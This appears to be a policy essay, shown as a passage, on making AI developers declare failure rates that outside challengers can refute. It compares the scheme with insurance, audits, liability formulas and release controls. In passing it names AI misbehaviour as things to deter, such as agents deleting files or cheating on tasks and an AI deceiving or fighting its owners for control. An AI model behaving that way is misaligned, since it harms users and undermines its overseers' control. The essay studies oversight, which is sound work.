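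Developers should have to report every payment or benefit they give to anyone who has tested their models, including grants, consulting fees, free computing time and special access. Publishing these reports would let rival laboratories look for suspicious payments, whereas the drug companies had to report only to the government. Reporting would catch few people willing to commit fraud, but it would make it harder to pass off a secret payment as ordinary business.

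A developer could openly use an ordinary bug bounty to avoid a $10 million penalty, by offering a researcher $35,000 for a finding on condition that the researcher never disclose it. The rules should let developers pay bounties but make any clause that waives the challenge right unenforceable. A researcher could then accept the bounty, give the developer time to fix the flaw, and still file a challenge if the declaration was false.

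Registering tests in advance makes it harder to hide their results, because a registered test with no reported outcome is a warning sign. But a laboratory could search for problems privately, ask the developer to pay for its silence, and register a test only if the developer refused. Random official checks help deter this, because even a developer that bought every outsider's silence would not know which declarations the government would test.

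### When rivals leave one another alone

AI developers have the skills and computing power to test one another's models, but may prefer not to challenge one another. A developer that exposes a rival earns $5 million at a 50 percent share. But if the rival then has an even chance of finding a false figure in the first developer's declarations, retaliation costs the first developer an average of $7 million, counting the penalty and the value of the low figure. Both do better by staying quiet, and they can reach that understanding without meeting or signing a contract.

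A truce in which developers avoid challenging each other's declarations would be hard to prove. One sign would be that developers regularly test rival models, and even publish unflattering results, but never file a challenge. The truce is most attractive to developers with inaccurate declarations, because they have much more to fear from retaliation. Universities and independent security firms have no declarations of their own to defend, so they can break the truce if they don't depend on developers for money or access.

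In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman proposes another way to give developers a reason to watch one another. If one company caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other leading AI companies would have to cover the rest. Each company's share would depend on its riskiness, estimated from measures such as its computing power and AI revenue. Friedman models the idea on the associations through which American insurers cover the obligations of a failed insurer.

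Suppose one of five developers has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $50 billion in damage, of which it could pay $10 billion. If the other four split the rest equally, each faces an average cost of $10 million a year. A challenge that forced the risky developer to remove the danger would save each of them that amount, which is more than the $7 million that retaliation would cost the challenger.

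However, a rival could get the same benefit by warning the developer privately, which would make the model safer but leave the false figure on the register. Each of the four would also prefer that another did the testing. Shared liability would give them no reason to check file deletions or other failures too small to exceed a company's ability to pay. If the regulator based each company's share on its declared level, under-declaring would also reduce what the company owed for other companies' disasters. Measures that don't depend on the declaration, such as Friedman's, avoid that problem.

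Insurers could also act as watchdogs. In a system of fine-insured bounties, large fines fund rewards for people who expose violations, and potential violators buy insurance against the fines. Extinction Bounties' *But Who Would Insure a Criminal?* predicts that insurers would behave like sophisticated risk managers, and that bounty hunters would take notice when an insurer drops a client. The insurance would make large fines easier to collect from companies that could not pay them on their own.

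Insurance also makes sham challenges more attractive. If an insurer pays the whole $10 million penalty and a friend of the developer collects a 90 percent reward, the two receive $9 million. The developer loses the $4 million that the low declaration was worth, which leaves them $5 million ahead. The developer would have to pay at least half the penalty itself to remove that profit.

The insurer may also want to buy a challenger's silence. It would save $500,000 by paying a laboratory $9.5 million instead of the penalty, and the laboratory would receive $500,000 more than its reward. A ban on secret settlements therefore has to cover insurers. Regulators could also require insurers to publish their premiums, because an insurer that knew of a hidden failure would probably charge more at the next renewal, and laboratories would notice the increase.

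## When to use the scheme instead of insurance, audits or liability

If insurers have good reason to watch developers, a regulator might require insurance instead of declarations. Other proposals rely on investors, auditors, courts or a government fee. The table compares who estimates the risk and who pays for a bad estimate under each proposal.

| Arrangement | Who states the risk | Who loses money if the figure is wrong | What settles it | Harms too large to pay for |
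|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration with a challenge right | The developer | The developer | A demonstration | Mostly outside the scheme, because nobody can demonstrate how likely they are |
| Compulsory liability insurance | An insurer, through its premium | The insurer | Claims by people the model harmed | Victims bear losses above the policy's limit |
| Catastrophe bonds | Investors, through the return they demand | The investors | A disaster that fits the bond's definition | Victims bear losses above the sum deposited |
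| Independent audit | The auditor | Often nobody, though the auditor may lose its licence | Company records, interviews and tests | The auditor can warn but doesn't pay |
| Extra liability for warning signs | Nobody in advance | The developer, after an accident | A court ruling | Heavy damages for small accidents are meant to prevent large ones |
| Payment to the public in advance | Unclear | The public, if the figure is too low | Nothing | The developer pays before they happen |
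| Government indemnity fee | Experts in a survey | The government, if the fee is too low | The other experts' answers | The developer pays in advance and the government covers what it can |

### Insurance and catastrophe bonds

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) argues for compulsory liability insurance because insurers lose money on claims if they charge too little and lose customers if they charge too much. An insurer also has reason to keep inspecting the developer, since its money is at risk for as long as the policy runs. The government would only have to set a minimum level of cover and check that insurers were solvent, which takes no expertise in AI. Weil cites as a precedent Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing body that began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who paid when badly wired buildings burned.

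Many insurers, though, currently want to cover less AI risk. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites a report that state commissioners approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. Specialist AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement out of its own funds.

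Weil replies that insurers covered satellite launches before they had any record of losses, and that they can charge more where the evidence is thin. But even if the law requires developers to buy insurance, insurers can refuse to sell it. Weil would accept that a developer unable to afford its premium has to slow down. That is reasonable if the premium is high because the model is dangerous, but less reasonable if it is high because the insurer doesn't know how dangerous the model is.

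AI insurance is hard to sell in large part because insurers know too little about the risks they would cover. According to CSIS, insurers can't see which models their customers run, what the customers use them for, or whether the safety controls they describe exist. A declaration scheme could make insurance easier to sell by giving insurers some of this information, in the form of declared failure rates that capable challengers have tried to refute.

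Insurance also misses the smallest and largest harms. Suppose a policy pays at most $300 million and there is a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a $50 billion disaster. The disaster would cause an average of $50 million in harm a year, but the insurer would pay an average of only $300,000. Weil concedes that premiums won't reflect such disasters, and wants insurers to disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones.

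A customer who loses $200 worth of files will rarely sue. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) warn that insurance probably won't work without liability, since a company has little need to insure against damages it will never owe. A fee on declared deletions would charge the developer for these losses even if no customer sued.

Catastrophe bonds could raise more money for large disasters. Investors deposit money in a separate company and the developer pays them a yearly return, but they lose some or all of the deposit if a defined disaster happens. Because investors deposit the money in advance, a developer's bankruptcy wouldn't affect the payout. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026), by Daniel Reti and Weil, assumes an average loss of 2 percent of the deposit a year and a return of 10 to 14 percent. At that return, if five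 developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would provide $350 million to $500 million. The essay suggests the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

Investors demand a return that covers the average loss they expect, plus a multiple of that loss as a reward for uncertainty. A regulator who sees only the return therefore can't tell how large a loss they expect. For example, a 12 percent return fits an average loss of 2 percent with a multiple of five, or 4 percent with a multiple of two.

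The bond also needs a definition of disaster. Waiting for a court to award damages is accurate but slow. Paying out when a measurable event occurs, such as an AI gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, is faster, but the payout may not match the damage. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) cites the CrowdStrike incident, a faulty software update that crashed computers worldwide in 2024, as an example of this mismatch. A declaration has a similar weakness, since an agent can meet its declared deletion rate and still do serious damage in another way.

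### Auditors

An auditor has access to records, staff and unreleased models that a challenger doesn't. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verification organisations. CSIS also recommends licensing such organisations, because their findings would help insurers judge the risk.

Weil objects that developers would choose and pay the verifiers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, issuers of securities shopped for the credit-rating agency that would give them the best rating, and Weil expects developers to do the same. The government could revoke the licences of lenient verifiers, but it would be relying on verifiers because it lacks the expertise it would need to spot leniency.

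A challenge right could discourage auditors from certifying false figures by making them share the penalty when a challenger refutes one. But if an honest report would cost an auditor a client worth $1 million, and challengers expose only one false figure in ten, the auditor's share would have to be at least $10 million, which a small firm might not have.

Challenge rights don't discipline a company on matters that challengers can't see at all, such as how it supervises its experimental agents. For those matters, it seems better for the regulator to assign the auditor and pay it from a levy on developers.

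### Extra liability and payment in advance

The economist Robin Hanson proposes higher damages for accidents that resemble a catastrophe in miniature. Overcoming Bias' *Foom Liability* addresses "foom", a scenario in which an AI system improves itself so fast that its owners lose control. Hanson expects many near misses for every such disaster, so a developer that works to avoid near misses should also make the disaster less likely. The damages would be

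D = (M + H) × F^N

where H is the harm to the victims, M and F are numbers that legislators choose, and N counts how many of eight warning signs contributed. The signs include self-improvement, intentional deception, negligent monitoring by the owner, and an AI fighting its owners for control. Liability would be strict, meaning that the victim wouldn't have to prove carelessness, and developers would have to carry insurance for it.

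With M at $1 million and F at 2, an accident that did $2 million of harm would cost $3 million if it involved no warning signs, $48 million with four, and $768 million with all eight. If legislators set F at 3, the accident with four signs would cost $243 million. Nobody has to estimate the probability of a catastrophe to apply the formula, but legislators need some view of it to choose F.

Weil has proposed a related rule, in which courts would award punitive damages for near misses. Trout objects that courts would be erratic in estimating how closely a small harm is tied to a catastrophe, and that developers might find good lawyers a more reliable investment than safety measures. Hanson's formula leaves less to a jury's judgment, though the two sides would still argue over whether monitoring was negligent or whether a deception was intentional.

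A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal records, which gives liability a large advantage over a challenge right. But somebody usually has to suffer harm before there can be a lawsuit, whereas a challenger can show that an agent deletes files by running it in a test folder.

Neither damages nor ordinary insurance works if everybody dies, because nobody would be left to make a claim. One answer, sometimes called apocalypse insurance, is for developers to pay people in advance for the risk imposed on them. If a life is valued at $10 million, a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death would require a payment of $10 per person, or $3.4 billion a year for 340 million Americans. A one-in-10-million risk would cost a tenth of that. The developer's bill would therefore differ by about $3 billion a year depending on which estimate was used, and no test could show which was right.

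Trout would also charge developers in advance, through a compulsory government indemnity fee on each training run above a certain size. The fee would depend on the likelihood of disaster estimated by the expert survey, so it could fall as experts became less worried. American nuclear plants, by contrast, once paid indemnity fees based only on their maximum power output, so an operator saved nothing by running its plant more carefully. Limited liability doesn't weaken a fee paid beforehand, although Trout acknowledges that the government couldn't compensate anyone for human extinction either.

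Of these proposals, the indemnity fee seems the best one to use with a declaration scheme. It would price the catastrophe estimates that challengers can't refute, and the declaration fee would cover countable failures.

### Permitting release or requiring a test

A regulator could also control releases directly instead of charging for risk. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) compares the two approaches for the case where the developer is more optimistic than the public and the regulator can't observe the developer's beliefs.

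Suppose a model is worth $100 million to its users, and the developer can charge them the full amount. The public expects the model to do $150 million of harm to other people, but the developer honestly expects $60 million. If the government taxes the harm after it happens, the developer expects to pay $60 million and releases the model, although the public expects a net loss of $50 million. The tax would lead to the right decision only if the developer and the public agreed about the risk.

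An advance tax based on the public's estimate of $150 million would stop this release. But the tax works badly when the developer can also try the model on a limited number of people first. An optimistic developer expects the trial to go well, so it values the results highly and wants to include too many people. The regulator could correct the tax if it knew how optimistic the developer was, but if asked, developers would pretend to be more worried than they are, because optimists would pay more. Under a declaration fee, they would be tempted to pretend to be less worried.

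Guerreiro and colleagues therefore favour a two-stage rule. If the expected harm is low enough compared with the benefits, the regulator permits full release. Otherwise, it allows a trial with a limited number of users, then either permits wider release or makes the developer withdraw the model. The regulator doesn't need to know the developer's beliefs, because a developer optimistic enough to want more users than the limit will go up to the limit. A harsh enough tax on developers that exceeded the limit would have the same effect, but only by acting as a limit itself.

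The size of the trial involves a trade-off. In the model, harm rises in proportion to the number of users, and the chance that a trial with μ users produces useful information is

(μ/κ)^α

where κ is the number of users that guarantees it and α is less than one. If κ is 1 million and α is 0.5, a trial with 10,000 users has a 10 percent chance of being informative, and one with 250,000 users has a 50 percent chance. The larger trial exposes 25 times as many people for five times the chance of learning something.

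When a release can't be reversed, as when a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, the regulator makes only one decision, permitting the release if the benefits exceed the expected harm and forbidding it otherwise. The two-stage rule also works under limited liability, because it doesn't depend on collecting money after a disaster.

The case for the rule rests on generous assumptions. It defines the best outcome by the public's beliefs, so a regulator who is far too fearful would block good AI models and the outcome would still count as best. In the paper's model, trial results are also public and accurate, but a real developer might choose the users, keep the logs and write the report. According to the paper, taxing actual harm works well when developers know much more than regulators, the two disagree little, and the government can enforce payment.

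### What a challenge right would add

Challengers could check the trial. Suppose 10,000 people each use the file-editing agent ten times, and the developer declares one deletion in 10,000 uses. With the users' permission, an independent laboratory examines the logs and finds 50 deletions instead of the expected ten. At that rate, 50 million customer uses over the following year would cause about 25,000 deletions. If the error is caught during the trial, the developer could fix the agent before most of them happen.

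The penalty would do little beforehand to restrain a developer that sincerely believes an overly optimistic figure, because it doesn't expect to lose a challenge, just as it doesn't expect to pay much tax on harm. The challenge right would instead change how long the mistake lasts. The regulator should still base the second decision on the logs and official tests, not on the declared level.

### Which risks suit the scheme

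The scheme suits failures that outsiders can reproduce cheaply with a public model and that happen often enough to be counted. Deleting files, cheating on ordinary tasks and passing private data to the wrong person could all qualify. The scheme adds most when the failure hurts somebody other than the buyer. Weil observes that manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories for serious tests because their customers are usually the people a faulty product would injure. Someone buying an AI agent has a similar reason to choose one that won't delete their own files, but a colleague whose files it deletes had no say in the purchase.

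A regulator should use something other than the scheme when the harm is very rare or irreversible, or when only the company can see it. Controlling releases works better for irreversible harm, and auditors with inside access are better suited to supervising unreleased models. Liability with compulsory insurance seems the natural choice for accidents that are uncommon but large enough to sue over, provided insurers will sell the cover.

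### Can the government compel a declaration?

In the United States, a law that forces a company to publish a risk figure may conflict with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. The closest recent ruling concerns greenhouse gases. *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (Stempel, 2026) reports that the federal appeals court for the western states partly blocked two California laws on November 9, 2026.

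According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the Ninth Circuit let California require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. It held that California probably violated the First Amendment by requiring companies to report indirect emissions, such as those of suppliers and customers, and by requiring them to report the financial risks they face from climate change.

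The US Chamber of Commerce had argued that the laws compelled "judgment-laden" speech on a contested policy, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Enforcement of California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261* (2025). At the hearing in January, the judges discussed how to distinguish standardised facts from narratives that depend on judgment (FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument* (2026)).

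By analogy, requiring developers to declare a deletion rate measured by a standard method looks fairly safe legally, while requiring them to estimate the chance of catastrophe looks vulnerable. An estimate of the losses that customers will cause with a model falls somewhere between, though its resemblance to indirect emissions counts against it. Deletion rates are also the easiest for challengers to test, so there are both legal and practical reasons to start with them.

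The ruling is preliminary, and courts may treat AI differently. Elon Musk's xAI is fighting a California law that makes AI developers disclose what they trained their models on. A district court refused to block the law, and California has urged the same appeals court to uphold that decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

A court may also be less willing to let the state punish a sincere but wrong estimate than a lie. A contract would reduce both problems, because a developer that volunteers for a scheme can promise to pay if its agent exceeds the declared rate, much as a manufacturer honours a warranty even if it described the product honestly.

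### A pilot

A state could try the scheme for a year with five volunteer developers and one kind of failure, an agent deleting files outside its assigned folder. Connecticut might be suitable. Weil reports that the state's new AI law creates a multiyear pilot in which the consumer-protection department may approve up to five verification organisations. One of them could act as adjudicator, as long as the developers neither chose nor paid it. The design and figures that follow are illustrative.

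Each developer enters four agents, and a lottery assigns ten of the 20 agents to the scheme. For each of those ten, the developer declares a rate of deletions per 10,000 uses. It pays a fee of $25,000 for each deletion in the declared rate and owes a penalty of $500,000 for each deletion by which the true rate exceeds it. The developer deposits a bond to cover the penalty. For each of the other ten agents, the developer publishes a rate with no fee or penalty. If a developer expects challengers to prove half of all excesses, and ignores the commercial value of looking safe, it does best to declare a rate that it thinks has a one-in-ten chance of being too low.

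Three independent teams receive $300,000 each to act as challengers, plus 90 percent of any penalty they win. Anyone else may file a challenge by posting a $5,000 bond. All testing happens in a closed environment, where the adjudicator also plants four altered agents that delete files ten times as often as declared.

At the end of the year, the state runs each of the 20 original agents 100,000 times, at a total cost of $1 million. It uses these runs only to measure how accurate the figures were, not to impose penalties. If the ten declared levels are correct and average one deletion per 10,000 runs, the state should count about 100 deletions among those agents, and rarely more than 120. If developers understate the other ten figures by half, the state should count about twice as many deletions as those figures predict. A pilot this small would reveal an understatement that large but could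 easily miss one of 20 percent.

| Measure | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Declared levels are closer to the official results than the figures without penalties | They are no closer |
| Information | Agents with higher declared levels delete more files | Most developers declare the same level |
| Challengers' skill | They find at least three of the four planted agents | They find one or none |
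| Disputes | The adjudicator rules on most challenges within 60 days | Most challenges stall over the definition of a deletion |
| Discoveries | Challengers find dangerous kinds of task that the official runs missed | The official runs reveal as much for less money |

Developers who volunteer will probably have more careful agents than those who don't, so good results wouldn't prove that a compulsory scheme would work. Bad results would be stronger evidence that it would fail, since the volunteers had agreed to the rules.

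The scheme may be hardest to justify against official testing. If the adjudicator costs $600,000, policing the ten declarations costs $1.5 million, or $150,000 each, while the state can run an agent 100,000 times for $50,000. For a failure this easy to count, the scheme is justified only if challengers discover things that official testers would miss. Otherwise, the state should test the agents itself and drop the declarations.
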